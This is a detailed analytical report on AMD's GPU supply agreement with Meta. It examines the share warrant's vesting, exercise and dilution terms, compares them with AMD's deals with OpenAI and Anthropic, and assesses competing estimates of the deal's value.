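A second supplier also reduces the risk from some shortages. If Nvidia delays a chip or sends its output to other customers, Meta can turn to AMD, which has reserved its own production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. But TSMC also makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, so a serious disruption there would hit both companies. Both also need high-bandwidth memory from the same few makers. ABI Research says Su warned that tight supply could affect the timetable for Meta's deliveries.

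AMD can probably offer Meta influence over future products more readily than Nvidia can, because a company that is trying to catch up has more reason to change its chip for one customer. AMD says the two companies now set requirements together, starting with the silicon, whereas Meta would once have chosen finished components at the end of a design cycle. It says this work has already shaped the MI500. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised Meta "deep codesign" too, but the February announcement mentioned no GPU made for Meta alone.

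The value of that influence depends on how well Meta judges what to ask for. If Ma and colleagues are right, Meta asked for a chip that one of its own AI groups would rather not use. Meta acknowledges in its MTIA article that AI models may change substantially in the two years that a chip design often takes to reach production. That is a reason to buy several designs, since they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

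### What it costs to run several kinds of chip

AI software spends most of its time in kernels, short routines that do the heavy calculations. Engineers tune these to suit a particular chip's memory and the shape of its arithmetic units. PyTorch lets developers write a model once for different hardware, but someone still has to supply fast kernels for each chip and retest them whenever the model or the software changes. Ibarra and colleagues report that the Google team and its partners spent hundreds of engineering hours optimising the first model they brought to the new TPU software.

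AMD's software is further along than that but still behind Nvidia's. Ibarra and colleagues say that developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, focus on Nvidia when a new model comes out and offer "passable" support for AMD on the first day. They also describe AMD as "still learning how to build a test-first software culture". ABI Research also finds less confidence in AMD's systems than in Nvidia's, although it regards the Meta deal as a significant vote of confidence in AMD.

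Meta can bear these costs better than most companies. It runs the same production models on GPUs and MTIA chips at the same time, and has built AI agents that write kernels. Jana van Greunen, Meta's director of PyTorch engineering, gave a conference talk on TPU software with two Google engineers in 2026. In their slides, *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), they called mixed fleets "the new standard" and the ability to move software between chips "an operational necessity". They were promoting a tool for that purpose, but van Greunen's involvement suggests that Meta expects to run several kinds of chip for a long time.

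Even with good software, using more than one kind of chip can require Meta to buy spare capacity. Suppose two services each need 100 racks at their busiest and 50 otherwise, and never peak together. If both can use the same racks, Meta needs 150. If each service runs well only on its own kind of chip, Meta needs 200, a third more. The more easily its software moves between chips, the less spare capacity Meta has to buy.

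The cost of porting software is largely fixed, which favours very large buyers. If supporting another kind of chip cost Meta $500 million a year (an invented figure), a 5% saving on hardware would cover it once Meta bought $10 billion worth a year. AMD's guidance is double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt, so Meta could reach that level by buying one gigawatt a year. A company buying a few hundred GPUs could not save enough to cover the cost.

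### Meta Compute and the need for capacity

Meta set up Meta Compute in January 2026 to run its data-centre expansion. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta plans to deploy tens of gigawatts, so even all six gigawatts from AMD would probably be less than half of the total. It also reports that Meta's capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and computers, was $72 billion in 2025 and was planned to reach up to $135 billion in 2026. *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the 2026 figure had risen to $145 billion, about twice the 2025 total.

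A company growing this quickly has good reason to buy from any supplier with suitable chips, and more reason to care about their price. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter 2026 revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, but costs rose 68% and operating profit fell 37% to $13.0 billion. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that capital spending nearly doubled, reducing free cash flow (the money left after investment), and that billions of dollars in settlements also reduced profit.

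Some reports make it less clear that Meta can't get enough chips, because they suggest it has computing capacity to rent out. In July, *Meta reportedly wants to start its own cloud computing business* (Hale, 2026) described plans to sell excess capacity to other companies. Two weeks later, Constantin reported that the AI developer Anthropic was in early talks to lease $10 billion of computing from Meta.

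But Meta was also negotiating to rent TPUs in December, so it probably has a surplus of some kinds of capacity and a shortage of others, or has a surplus only at some times. A cloud business would also make large orders less risky, because Meta could rent out whatever it didn't need. The half-size AMD chip would be a poor fit for that plan, since outside customers mostly want to run large language models.

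### Did the warrant win the order?

Sceptics suspect that Meta chose AMD for the shares it could earn. On the February call, Vivek Arya of BofA Securities asked why AMD was giving away equity if demand for its chips was so strong. Su answered that Meta was "making a big bet" on AMD, and that a deployment of this size would bring AMD revenue and help its software and the wider ecosystem mature. This fairly describes what AMD gains, but it also partly supports Arya's point, since a supplier with software as mature as Nvidia's would not need to pay a customer to help improve it. Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia's customers "line up anyway", even though Nvidia offers no equity for orders.

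Meta's earlier purchases are evidence against the strongest version of this view. Meta had installed hundreds of megawatts of Instinct GPUs and used them in production before the warrant existed, so it evidently found AMD's chips useful without a warrant. Its TPU deals with Google are further evidence. Meta was ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on this other alternative to Nvidia, although reports of the deals mention no equity for Meta.

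The warrant more plausibly explains the size of the order. Committing to a full gigawatt was a big step up, and it was for a rack system that AMD had not yet shipped, with software that still trailed Nvidia's. Shares at one cent each work like a discount on the chips, and a large enough discount can make up for slower software or a greater risk of delay. AMD's only other 6-gigawatt agreement at the time, with OpenAI, came with a similar warrant.

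Outsiders can't tell whether Meta would have placed the same order without the shares, because neither AMD's price per gigawatt nor what Nvidia would have charged for equivalent capacity is public. The size of the discount that the shares provide depends on AMD's share price and on how many GPUs Meta buys.

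## How does the share warrant work?

AMD shares vest under the warrant, meaning that Meta has earned them, once Meta has bought enough GPUs and AMD's share price has risen far enough. Meta can then exercise that part of the warrant, which means buying the vested shares for one cent each, only if it has also met further technical and commercial conditions.

At one cent each, all 160 million shares would cost Meta only $1.6 million, about a third of the reported price of a single Helios rack. One cent is also the par value of AMD's stock, a nominal amount below which a company generally can't issue its shares. AMD and Meta agreed that the warrant price could never fall below par, so the initial price is the lowest their terms allow.

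Meta in effect receives the shares in return for its GPU orders. In a clause on income tax, the two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a "sales discount, allowance, or rebate" on the products Meta buys.

### What Meta has to buy

The first portion of the warrant vests when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt, and the rest vests as Meta's purchases grow to six gigawatts. In its securities filing, AMD used the word "shipment" for the first gigawatt but "purchasing" for all six. It is unclear from the public terms whether a purchase means an order, a delivery or a payment.

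Whether orders or only deliveries count could matter towards the end, because the warrant expires on February 23, 2031, less than five years after shipments were due to begin in the second half of 2026. If only delivered GPUs count, Meta must receive an average of about 1.3 to 1.45 gigawatts a year to reach six in time, compared with 1.2 under Su's five-year schedule. If orders count, Meta could reach the total well before the last racks arrive.

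GPUs bought by Meta's affiliates also count, as do those bought by authorised third parties "for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates". A cloud company that bought Instinct racks could presumably help Meta earn shares if it leased all of them to Meta, but probably not if it divided them among several customers. The published wording doesn't apply this limit to GPUs that Meta buys itself, so Meta might still earn shares on racks whose capacity it later rents out.

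AMD has not published the size of any tranche. There may be six equal ones of about 26.7 million shares, one for each gigawatt. AMD could also have made the first tranche large to win the initial order, or the later ones larger to keep Meta buying.

### How high AMD's shares have to rise

Vesting also depends on AMD's share price passing set thresholds, which rise to $600 for the final tranche. AMD has made only that final threshold public. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that in the first quarter, when the companies signed the agreement, AMD bought back 1.1 million of its own shares for $221 million, or about $200 each. The price therefore had to roughly triple before the whole warrant could vest.

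The thresholds give AMD's other shareholders some protection, because Meta can't earn the last tranche unless their shares have also reached $600. But a general boom in AI stocks could lift AMD's share price past a threshold even if Meta's order contributed little, and the price could fall after Meta's shares vest.

AMD and Meta also haven't disclosed how they measure the share price against the vesting thresholds. They could use a single day's close or an average over several weeks. The price might have to be above the threshold when Meta reaches the matching purchase milestone, or it might only need to have passed the threshold once. The warrant includes a five-day average for valuing the shares at exercise, but nothing public connects that average to the vesting thresholds.

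In early October 2026, AMD's stock rose above $600, prompting Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. Meta did not get the shares, because it had bought far less than six gigawatts of GPUs. According to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026), AMD reported that no warrant shares had vested by September 26, and its stock closed at about $484 on November 3. If the price has to pass $600 only once, the October rise may have met that condition permanently. If the contract requires a high average price over a long period, or a high price when Meta completes its purchases, the October rise may not count.

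Conversely, Meta could buy all six gigawatts and still lose some of the shares, for a reason largely outside its control. Suppose it finishes buying by 2030, but AMD's shares trade at $450 from then until the warrant expires, and the October 2026 rise did not count. Tranches with lower thresholds could vest, but the final one could not. A rise to $600 in 2032 would not help, because the warrant would already have expired.

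### The conditions Meta must meet before exercise

Meta cannot exercise a vested tranche until it has met what AMD calls "certain other technical and commercial conditions". The contract lists them in a separate schedule, which AMD redacted in full. They might require Meta to get particular software working on Instinct GPUs, to use the chips in production, or to pay on time. These are guesses, though AMD would have good reason to want the first two, since it hopes Meta's work will improve AMD's software for other customers.

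If AMD ships the first gigawatt and its share price passes the first threshold before Meta has met all the technical conditions, the first tranche vests, but Meta does not yet have shares it can vote or sell. Meta loses the tranche if it still hasn't met the conditions when the warrant expires. Vesting therefore gives Meta less than it gives staff in most employee share plans, who usually own their shares once they vest.

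### What AMD has kept private

The warrant is a public document, but the schedules that would let an outsider work out when Meta will get its shares are blank.

| Term | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| GPU purchases | First tranche at 1 GW shipped, full vesting at 6 GW purchased | Milestones in between, and how a gigawatt is counted |
| Tranches | 160 million shares in total | Number and size |
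| AMD's share price | $600 for the final tranche | Lower thresholds, and how the price is measured |
| Conditions before exercise | Technical and commercial, for Meta to meet | What they are |
| Resale | Some buyers need AMD's approval | Their names |

AMD justified the redactions on the standard legal grounds that the information is not material and that the company treats it as private or confidential. Competitors and other large customers would like to see the schedules. But the schedules also seem material to AMD shareholders, who can't tell whether the first gigawatt will lead to 10 million new shares or 50 million. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that AMD expects to say more about the timing during 2027.

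### How Meta would take the shares

Once a tranche is exercisable, Meta can take all or part of it by sending AMD an exercise form. It can pay the one-cent price in cash. Or it can choose a "cashless exercise", in which it gives up a few of the shares instead of paying. The warrant sets the number it receives with this formula:

X = Y × (A − B) / A

Y is the number of shares Meta is exercising, A is the market value of one share, B is the warrant price, and X is the number of shares Meta receives. The companies calculate A as AMD's average share price over the five trading days before the exercise date, weighted by the number of shares traded at each price.

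If Meta exercised the warrant for 10 million shares when A was $500, paying in cash would cost $100,000. In a cashless exercise, Meta would receive 10,000,000 × 499.99 / 500, or 9,999,800 shares. It would give up 200 shares, worth the same $100,000.

With a more ordinary warrant, the choice between cash and cashless exercise would greatly change the number of new shares. At an exercise price of $300, a cashless exercise of the same 10 million shares would produce only 4 million. At one cent, AMD issues almost the full number either way, so for existing shareholders the warrant amounts to a promise of nearly free shares.

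Cashless exercise may still have a legal advantage. Buyers of unregistered shares normally have to hold them for a time before reselling them to the public. US rules can let an investor who exercises without paying cash count the time it has held the warrant toward that period. The companies refer to those rules in their terms.

AMD must deliver the shares within five business days, or later if regulators have to approve the transaction first. For example, US antitrust agencies may have to review it under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which covers some large share purchases. AMD and Meta have agreed to work together to get any approval needed, but neither has to sell a business or give up a contract to satisfy a regulator.

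If Meta has irrevocably committed to an exercise by February 23, 2031 and is waiting only for regulators, it gets another 180 days to complete the exercise. GPU purchases and increases in AMD's share price during the extension do not count toward the warrant's conditions. Meta still loses any shares that have not vested by the original date, and any vested shares for which it has not met the remaining conditions.

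If Meta has met every condition for some shares but hasn't exercised the warrant for them by the deadline, the warrant exercises automatically, so Meta doesn't lose them. The same happens if AMD ends the purchase agreement early for cause, subject to any regulatory approval.

### Whether Meta can sell

Meta can't sell the warrant itself without AMD's written consent, although it can transfer it to an affiliate it controls. The restriction makes sense for AMD, which granted the warrant to encourage Meta in particular to buy its GPUs.

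The shares are much easier to sell. The warrant doesn't require Meta to hold them for a fixed period after exercise, though securities law limits resale. Meta needs AMD's consent to sell them privately to anyone on a list of "restricted persons". AMD redacted the list, which may well include competitors or activist investors. The restriction does not cover ordinary sales on the stock market, underwritten public offerings, or large block sales in which Meta doesn't know the buyer beforehand.

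AMD has also agreed to help Meta sell its shares. Under AMD's *Registration Rights Agreement* (2026), Meta can require AMD, one time only, to register shares for an underwritten public offering if the sale is expected to raise at least $100 million. Meta can also add its shares to certain offerings that AMD is already making. AMD must help with up to one registered block trade a year and five in total. AMD pays the registration costs, and Meta pays the underwriters' discounts and commissions.

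These limits apply only to AMD's help, so Meta could also sell through the market under the normal resale rules. Meta might therefore become a long-term shareholder in AMD, or it might sell each tranche soon after getting it and treat the proceeds as a discount on its GPUs.

### How much of AMD Meta could own

If Meta exercises the warrant, AMD will issue new shares and everyone else's percentage of the company will fall, which is called dilution. AMD's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) gives 1,630,410,843 shares outstanding on January 30, 2026, shortly before the deal. The table starts from that number and assumes that only the warrant changes it.

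| Shares issued | Total afterwards | As a share of the old total | As a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7 million (guess at a first tranche) | 1.657 billion | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 160 million (Meta's full warrant) | 1.790 billion | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| 320 million (Meta's and OpenAI's) | 1.950 billion | 19.6% | 16.4% |

The last column shows ownership as a percentage of AMD's total shares, including the new ones issued to Meta. Someone who owned 1% of AMD before the deal would own about 0.91% after Meta fully exercised its warrant. If OpenAI also fully exercised its equal warrant, that holding would fall to about 0.84%, and Meta's stake would fall from 8.9% to 8.2%.

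News reports often gave a rounder figure. Entrepreneur India's *Meta Partners with AMD To Deploy 6 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs* (2026) described the 160 million shares as "reportedly a 10 per cent stake". That is close to 9.8%, but it leaves the new shares out of AMD's total share count. For Meta to own 10% after exercise, AMD would have had to offer it about 181 million shares. "Stake" is also misleading, since Meta acquired no shares when it signed and may never earn all of them.

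The warrant is for a number of shares rather than a percentage of AMD, so Meta's potential stake will fall if AMD issues shares to employees or to pay for acquisitions, and rise if AMD buys back shares. Buybacks could also offset the warrant's dilution, but at the first quarter's pace of 1.1 million shares, AMD would need about 36 years to buy back 160 million.

The number of shares in the warrant would change if AMD split its stock or paid a dividend. If AMD split each share into two, Meta's 160 million shares would become 320 million, and the percentage of AMD it could own would stay the same. A dividend paid while the warrant was outstanding would also increase the number, to make up for the dividends Meta can't collect on shares it hasn't taken. For example, a $5 dividend on a $500 share would multiply the number by 500/495, to about 161.6 million.

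AMD's shareholders have authorised 4 billion shares, and the company had issued about 1.7 billion by the end of March 2026. It should be able to honour both warrants without asking shareholders to raise the limit.

### Votes and board seats

The warrant gives Meta no votes in AMD, even for vested shares, until Meta exercises it and becomes the registered owner of the shares. The shares are ordinary common stock, so Meta could then vote on directors, mergers and other matters on the same terms as other shareholders. If Meta acquired and kept all 160 million shares, it would have up to 8.9% of the votes, which could affect the outcome of a close vote but is far from enough to control AMD.

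The warrant's public text does not give Meta a seat on AMD's board or the right to nominate a director. The redacted schedules cover vesting, exercise, standard forms and restricted buyers, so they are unlikely to include either.

If Meta built up a large holding, the public would probably learn of it, because US securities rules generally require investors to disclose a holding of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. Based on AMD's January share count, Meta would pass that level at about 86 million shares, a little over half the number covered by the warrant.

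## How closely does the deal follow AMD's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI?

The main terms of Meta's deal are almost identical to those AMD agreed with OpenAI four and a half months earlier. The maximum order, the binding first gigawatt, the number and price of the warrant shares and the final share-price threshold are all the same. On AMD's February call, UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri told Su that it sounded like "the exact same deal". The deals differ mainly in the chips and in how easily each buyer can pay for them.

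The table compares the terms in AMD's two securities filings and the warrants attached to them.

| Term | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | October 5, 2025 | February 23, 2026 |
| Purchase contract | New agreement | Eighth amendment to a 2023 agreement |
| Binding order | 1 GW of MI450 Series GPUs | 1 GW "equivalent" of certain Instinct GPUs |
| Warrant | 160 million shares at $0.01 | 160 million shares at $0.01 |
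| First tranche | After delivery of the first gigawatt | On shipment of the first gigawatt |
| Full vesting | 6 GW purchased | 6 GW "equivalent" purchased |
| Final share-price threshold | $600 | $600 |
| Other share-price conditions | Unspecified "stock performance thresholds" | None mentioned |
| Warrant expires | October 5, 2030 | February 23, 2031 |
| Extra time for regulatory approval | None | Up to 180 days |

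### Differences in the wording

OpenAI's first gigawatt must consist of MI450 Series GPUs, and AMD measures it in gigawatts. For Meta, AMD used the terms "gigawatt equivalent" and "certain" Instinct products. This looser wording probably allows for Meta's custom chip, which, unlike OpenAI's standard product, may need a conversion rule.

Shipment normally comes before delivery, so Meta's first tranche could vest slightly earlier in the process than OpenAI's. For a single rack, the gap might be days or weeks. It would be longer if the OpenAI contract defines delivery to include installation and testing, but AMD has not published its definition of delivery.

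Both buyers can count GPUs that other companies purchase for them. Meta can count these only if they are for its "sole benefit", but AMD described no such limit for OpenAI, which rents much of its computing from cloud companies. Racks that a cloud company shares between OpenAI and other customers might therefore count, unless the unpublished purchase agreement rules this out.

OpenAI may have to meet a condition that Meta does not. Besides the price targets that rise to $600, AMD mentioned "stock performance thresholds" for OpenAI without explaining them. They might compare AMD's shares with an index of other chip companies, for example. If they are a separate condition, the shares are harder for OpenAI to earn than for Meta. AMD redacted both vesting schedules, so outsiders cannot check whether the middle tranches match, and Arcuri's description of the "exact same deal" is confirmed only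 for the main terms.

The $600 threshold was also a little easier for Meta to reach. AMD's shares closed at $164.67 before the OpenAI announcement, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*, and at $196.60 before Meta's, according to Fintool. The price had to rise to about 3.6 times its starting level for OpenAI but only about 3.1 times for Meta, and each company had five years from signing. A block of 160 million shares was worth about 19% more when Meta got its warrant than when OpenAI did.

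Meta also has more time to buy the GPUs. AMD (2025) planned to start OpenAI's first deployment in the second half of 2026, and it later planned to begin shipping to Meta in the same period, but OpenAI's warrant expires four and a half months sooner. If only delivered GPUs count, OpenAI must receive an average of about 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts a year to earn every share, compared with about 1.3 to 1.45 for Meta. AMD would have to supply the two companies with around 3 gigawatts a year in total.

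Much of Meta's warrant repeats OpenAI's word for word, including the formula for cashless exercise, but the parties changed some clauses in Meta's favour. Under OpenAI's warrant, AMD alone determines the market value of the shares at exercise and controls the strategy for getting antitrust approval, whereas under Meta's, the two companies do both jointly. OpenAI has at least one better term, because AMD may not unreasonably refuse consent if OpenAI wants to sell shares to a buyer on the restricted list. Meta's warrant has no such protection. OpenAI's warrant was evidently the starting point for Meta's, and Meta negotiated from there. That doesn't show who proposed using it, since AMD's lawyers would naturally reuse a document they already had.

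### The chips and the question of overlap

OpenAI is buying AMD's standard MI450 Series, while AMD is making a variant of it for Meta. Su said this was the first time AMD had built a custom GPU "of this style" on the MI450 architecture. The Meta partnership also includes the Venice and Verano CPUs, and AMD wrote in its press release that the two companies would align their GPU and CPU plans. The OpenAI agreement is about GPUs. AMD did not announce a comparable CPU programme with OpenAI, although OpenAI will get EPYC CPUs in any standard Helios racks it uses.

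These differences make the Meta deal broader and possibly harder for Meta to abandon, because Meta would be giving up hardware designed around its own software. They also leave AMD more exposed to Meta's decisions. If OpenAI cancels, AMD can sell the standard MI455X to another customer, but it may struggle to find another buyer for Meta's chip, which has much less memory.

Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, asked on the February call whether the two orders overlapped. OpenAI can buy through third parties, so investors might have worried that AMD was announcing some of the same hardware twice. Buchalter thought this unlikely because Meta had no cloud business. Su said "there's no overlap", because the agreement was for Meta's workloads and its GPU was optimised for them. The two agreements therefore total up to 12 gigawatts, of which 2 are binding. Su did not answer Buchalter's other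 question, about how the deals compared in timing and value.

Her answer is convincing for the first gigawatt but less certain for later ones, since Meta was reportedly planning by July to sell spare computing capacity to other companies. If Meta rented AMD racks to OpenAI, the companies would need a rule to stop the same GPUs from counting towards both warrants. The purchase agreements may well include one, and there is no report of Meta and OpenAI planning such a rental.

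### The two buyers' finances

Meta can pay for AMD's chips out of a very profitable business, although its operating profit fell in the third quarter of 2026. It had already invested $14.3 billion in the AI data company Scale, as Fortune noted when reporting the AMD deal. OpenAI was making large losses when it signed in October 2025 and depended on investors and business partners to fund its growth. It had also agreed to buy chips from Nvidia and develop its own with Broadcom, so AMD was competing with other suppliers for money that OpenAI had yet to raise.

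The two agreements could therefore fail for different reasons. OpenAI might want all six gigawatts but be unable to pay for them, while Meta could probably pay but might prefer its own chips or those from Nvidia or Google. Signing Meta made AMD less dependent on OpenAI's fundraising, although a general fall in AI spending could still hurt both orders.

The warrant also matters more to a buyer that is short of money. The AI Report's *The OpenAI x AMD Deal* argues that AMD is "essentially financing the entire purchase through equity", because 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion at $600 each, roughly its estimate of the hardware's cost. But OpenAI must buy all six gigawatts before the last tranche vests, so it can't use that tranche to pay for them. Earlier tranches could help pay for later purchases if AMD's share price passes each threshold in time and OpenAI meets the technical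 and commercial conditions. OpenAI, or a company buying for it, still has to find the money for the first gigawatt elsewhere.

Under the US Investment Company Act, a company with too much of its wealth in other companies' securities can face the rules that apply to investment funds. A large holding of AMD shares could create that problem for OpenAI, so AMD agreed to let OpenAI transfer the warrant or the shares to outside institutions if it does. These may include OpenAI's own investors, but not AMD's competitors. Meta has no such right, presumably because its much larger business made one unnecessary.

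### Would every large customer now want a warrant?

The two deals were similar enough that analysts asked whether AMD had set a precedent for its largest customers. Arcuri asked whether Meta had seen OpenAI's terms and offered to sign if it got the same ones, and whether Amazon or another large buyer would now want them too. Vivek Arya of BofA Securities asked whether "every MI450 customer" would want shares.

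Su told Arya that she did not think so, because not every MI450 customer was "of this size and scale". She told Arcuri that AMD had not set out to repeat the OpenAI arrangement, that Meta had long been a strong partner, and that the MI450 would have done well without the agreement. She added that "probably only a handful of companies" were deploying AI hardware at this scale.

She did not say whether Meta had asked for OpenAI's terms or would have signed without them. AMD and OpenAI stated in their warrant that it was "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement. Meta's warrant has no such statement, which is weak evidence that the shares mattered less to Meta. Both warrants are sales discounts for tax purposes, and a buyer that knows a competitor got a discount will usually ask for one.

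Su's reply also left room for more warrants. If size justified the first two, the few other companies as large as Meta and OpenAI had a reason to ask for their own, and those customers' terms matter most to AMD's shareholders. ABI Research offers a better argument for AMD when it calls the two buyers "lighthouse" customers, meaning early customers whose choice encourages others to follow. A supplier might reasonably offer warrants to win its first large orders in a new market, then charge later customers full price once the product has proved itself. AMD's deals since February are a first test of that idea.

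### Anthropic's agreement in July 2026

On July 22, 2026, AMD announced that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 Series GPUs. James (2026) reports in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* that the first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027 and that Anthropic was already using AMD's MI355X. AMD is to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

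In this investment, AMD pays cash for part of Anthropic and issues no new shares, so its existing shareholders keep their percentage of AMD. Under Meta's warrant, AMD gives up some of its own equity for almost no cash, in the hope of selling more GPUs.

Buying shares and issuing a warrant also have different costs for AMD. If AMD pays a fair price for $5 billion of Anthropic shares, it receives an asset worth what it paid and gives no discount on the chips. It would later gain or lose money as the value of those shares changed. The deal contains a hidden subsidy only if AMD pays more for the shares than they are worth. A warrant to buy AMD shares at one cent each is a concession from the start, and it costs AMD's other shareholders more as AMD's share price rises.

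AMD's commitment to Anthropic is also smaller per gigawatt. If AMD invests the full $5 billion and Anthropic takes both gigawatts, AMD will have invested $2.5 billion per gigawatt. Meta's warrant covers about 26.7 million shares per gigawatt, worth about $5.2 billion at the price just before the Meta deal was announced, and AMD gets no asset in return for those shares.

The investment gives Anthropic cash that it can spend immediately, including on AMD's chips. Anthropic exchanges its own shares for that cash, whereas Meta gets AMD's shares as an extra. AMD will also become a larger customer of Anthropic. It plans to "broadly adopt" Claude for software development, particularly for ROCm, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

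Anthropic's agreement supports Su's narrow prediction, since a large MI450 customer signed without getting an AMD warrant. It is weaker evidence against the broader worry that big customers would expect some financial help from AMD, because Anthropic got up to $5 billion. Nvidia's investments in its own customers had already shown that buyers could ask for such help.

Size doesn't explain the different treatment very well, either. Anthropic's two gigawatts is a third of Meta's maximum but twice what Meta has firmly agreed to buy. Anthropic's need for money may explain more, because a warrant that pays out after years of purchases is less useful to a fast-growing private company than cash. AMD's bargaining position may also have been stronger in July, with OpenAI and Meta already signed. But Anthropic had other options. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic had agreed to buy billions of dollars'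 worth of chips from Google and Broadcom and up to a gigawatt of capacity from Nvidia.

### AMD's other large customers

In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) named nine companies that were deploying Helios: Anthropic, Cirrascale, HUMAIN, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Tensorwave and Vultr. AMD has disclosed share warrants for only two of them, OpenAI and Meta. Its quarterly report of May 6, which Filings Digest (2026) quotes, describes the two warrants together and gives them identical headline terms. US rules would probably have required AMD to disclose another warrant of that size promptly, as it did with these two.

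Microsoft is the most useful comparison because it builds data centres on a scale similar to Meta's. In the same week as the Anthropic deal, AMD announced that Microsoft was putting Helios racks in its cloud data centres. There is no sign that Microsoft got a warrant, which suggests that not every buyer of that size can insist on one. But AMD did not publish quantities or prices in its list of customers, so Microsoft's order may be far smaller than Meta's, or AMD may have given it an ordinary price discount instead.

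Oracle's published order is smaller. The company announced in October 2025 that it would start with 50,000 MI450 GPUs, or about a fifth of a gigawatt at a rough estimate of 245,000 GPUs per gigawatt. An order of that size is little evidence of what another six-gigawatt customer would demand.

By early December 2026, AMD had not had to give every MI450 customer a warrant. Arcuri's question about another buyer on Meta's scale remains unanswered because no third customer has announced a six-gigawatt agreement with AMD.

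### An older case: Plug Power, Amazon and Walmart

Suppliers had offered shares to large customers before, although Filings Digest calls the structure of AMD's warrants "unprecedented". In April 2017 Plug Power, an American hydrogen fuel cell maker, issued Amazon a warrant for about 55 million shares. Some vested immediately, and the rest were to vest as Amazon spent up to $600 million on Plug's products, mainly fuel cells for forklift trucks. Amazon could buy the early tranches at about $1.19 a share, close to the market price, so it would gain only if Plug's shares rose.

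Three months later, Plug gave Walmart a warrant for the same number of shares on similar terms. Arcuri was worried about this pattern, in which a company gives equity to one major customer and then gives the same amount to the next.

Amazon bought Plug's equipment, and Plug's shares rose about tenfold in 2020, which made the warrant much more expensive for Plug. At the end of that year, Plug waived Amazon's remaining purchase conditions, so the last shares vested at once. Because Plug had to deduct the value of the warrants from its sales, it reported negative revenue for 2020.

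Amazon received a second warrant from Plug in 2022, for 16 million shares at an initial exercise price of about $23 each, in connection with up to $2.1 billion of purchases. Plug's shares later fell to a few dollars, so it made no sense for Amazon to exercise the warrant. A similar fall would not make AMD's warrants worthless, because Meta and OpenAI pay only one cent a share. AMD relies on the vesting conditions for protection. A low share price can stop tranches from vesting, but shares that have already vested keep nearly their full market value.

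## How much is the deal worth?

AMD did not give a total value when it announced the agreement. News reports that day put it at either up to $60 billion or more than $100 billion. For six gigawatts, $60 billion works out to $10 billion per gigawatt of hardware, and $100 billion to almost $17 billion. The reported price of a Helios rack fits the higher figure better.

### The $60 billion figure

The lower figure came from Reuters. Khaleej Times' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* (2026) is an early version of the story, published before US markets opened on February 24. It reports that AMD agreed to sell Meta "up to $60 billion worth of artificial intelligence chips" over five years. Virginia Business (2026) ran a later version with the same headline and figure, credited to Reuters.

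Both versions attribute the $60 billion to AMD, but neither explains how it was calculated. In its press release, AMD promised only "substantial multi-year revenue growth", and its executives gave no total on the investor call. The number could have come from a news briefing Su held that day. But she declined to be more specific than "double-digit billions" per gigawatt when Bloomberg reported on the deal, so Reuters may have multiplied six gigawatts by $10 billion, the smallest amount that phrase can mean.

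If so, "up to $60 billion" is misleading, because all six gigawatts would cost at least that much, and most readers would have taken the figure as a maximum. "Up to" does make sense for the quantity, since Meta might buy fewer than six gigawatts.

Other outlets differ on what the number covers. Reuters applied it to AI chips and mentioned the CPUs as an addition. Gerstl's *Meta and AMD Agree on Delivery of AI Chips* gives about $60 billion for a contract that includes CPUs, and also takes the 6 gigawatts to be the rated power of the GPUs alone. Those two claims are hard to believe together, because if only the GPUs' power counts, a gigawatt might cover about 5,400 racks, and $10 billion per gigawatt would come to less than $1.9 million per rack, about a third of the reported price.

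### The $100 billion figure

The higher figure came from the Wall Street Journal, also on February 24. Other outlets repeated it with varying caution. SiliconANGLE's *AMD shares jump 8% on $100B+ AI chip deal with Meta* (2026) says that, according to the Journal, the total "could top" $100 billion. Gulf Industry describes the deal as "valued at" more than that. The Associated Press story in Fortune gives no source for its figure. Its headline puts the deal at "up to $100 billion", while its text says the deal is potentially worth more.

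Tom's Hardware gives the most useful account of what the Journal was counting. It describes the figure as AMD's revenue, at "tens of billions" of dollars per gigawatt. Taken literally, that means at least $20 billion per gigawatt, or $120 billion for all six. But people often use the phrase loosely, and $17 billion per gigawatt would be enough to bring the total above $100 billion.

Windows Report's *AMD and Meta Sign Massive Multi-Year AI GPU Partnership* cites analysts who expected $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, or $90 billion to $120 billion in total. The article is weak support for the higher figure because it doesn't name the analysts and says six gigawatts would require hundreds of thousands of GPUs, when about 1.5 million is more likely.

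### What AMD's executives said

On the February call, Hu said the deployment should bring AMD data-centre AI revenue of "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". Su left out "significant" and said she was talking about revenue from "let's call it the GPUs". Hu's phrase suggests well over $10 billion per gigawatt, and might also cover networking and other parts of the rack. But "double-digit billions" could mean anything from $10 billion to $99 billion, so it is useful mainly as a minimum.

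Blayne Curtis, an analyst at Jefferies, asked Su whether Meta's deal had the same economics as OpenAI's. He said AMD had previously discussed a range of dollars per gigawatt and suggested that OpenAI might be at the lower end. Su repeated the double-digit figure and did not say where in the range either customer fell.

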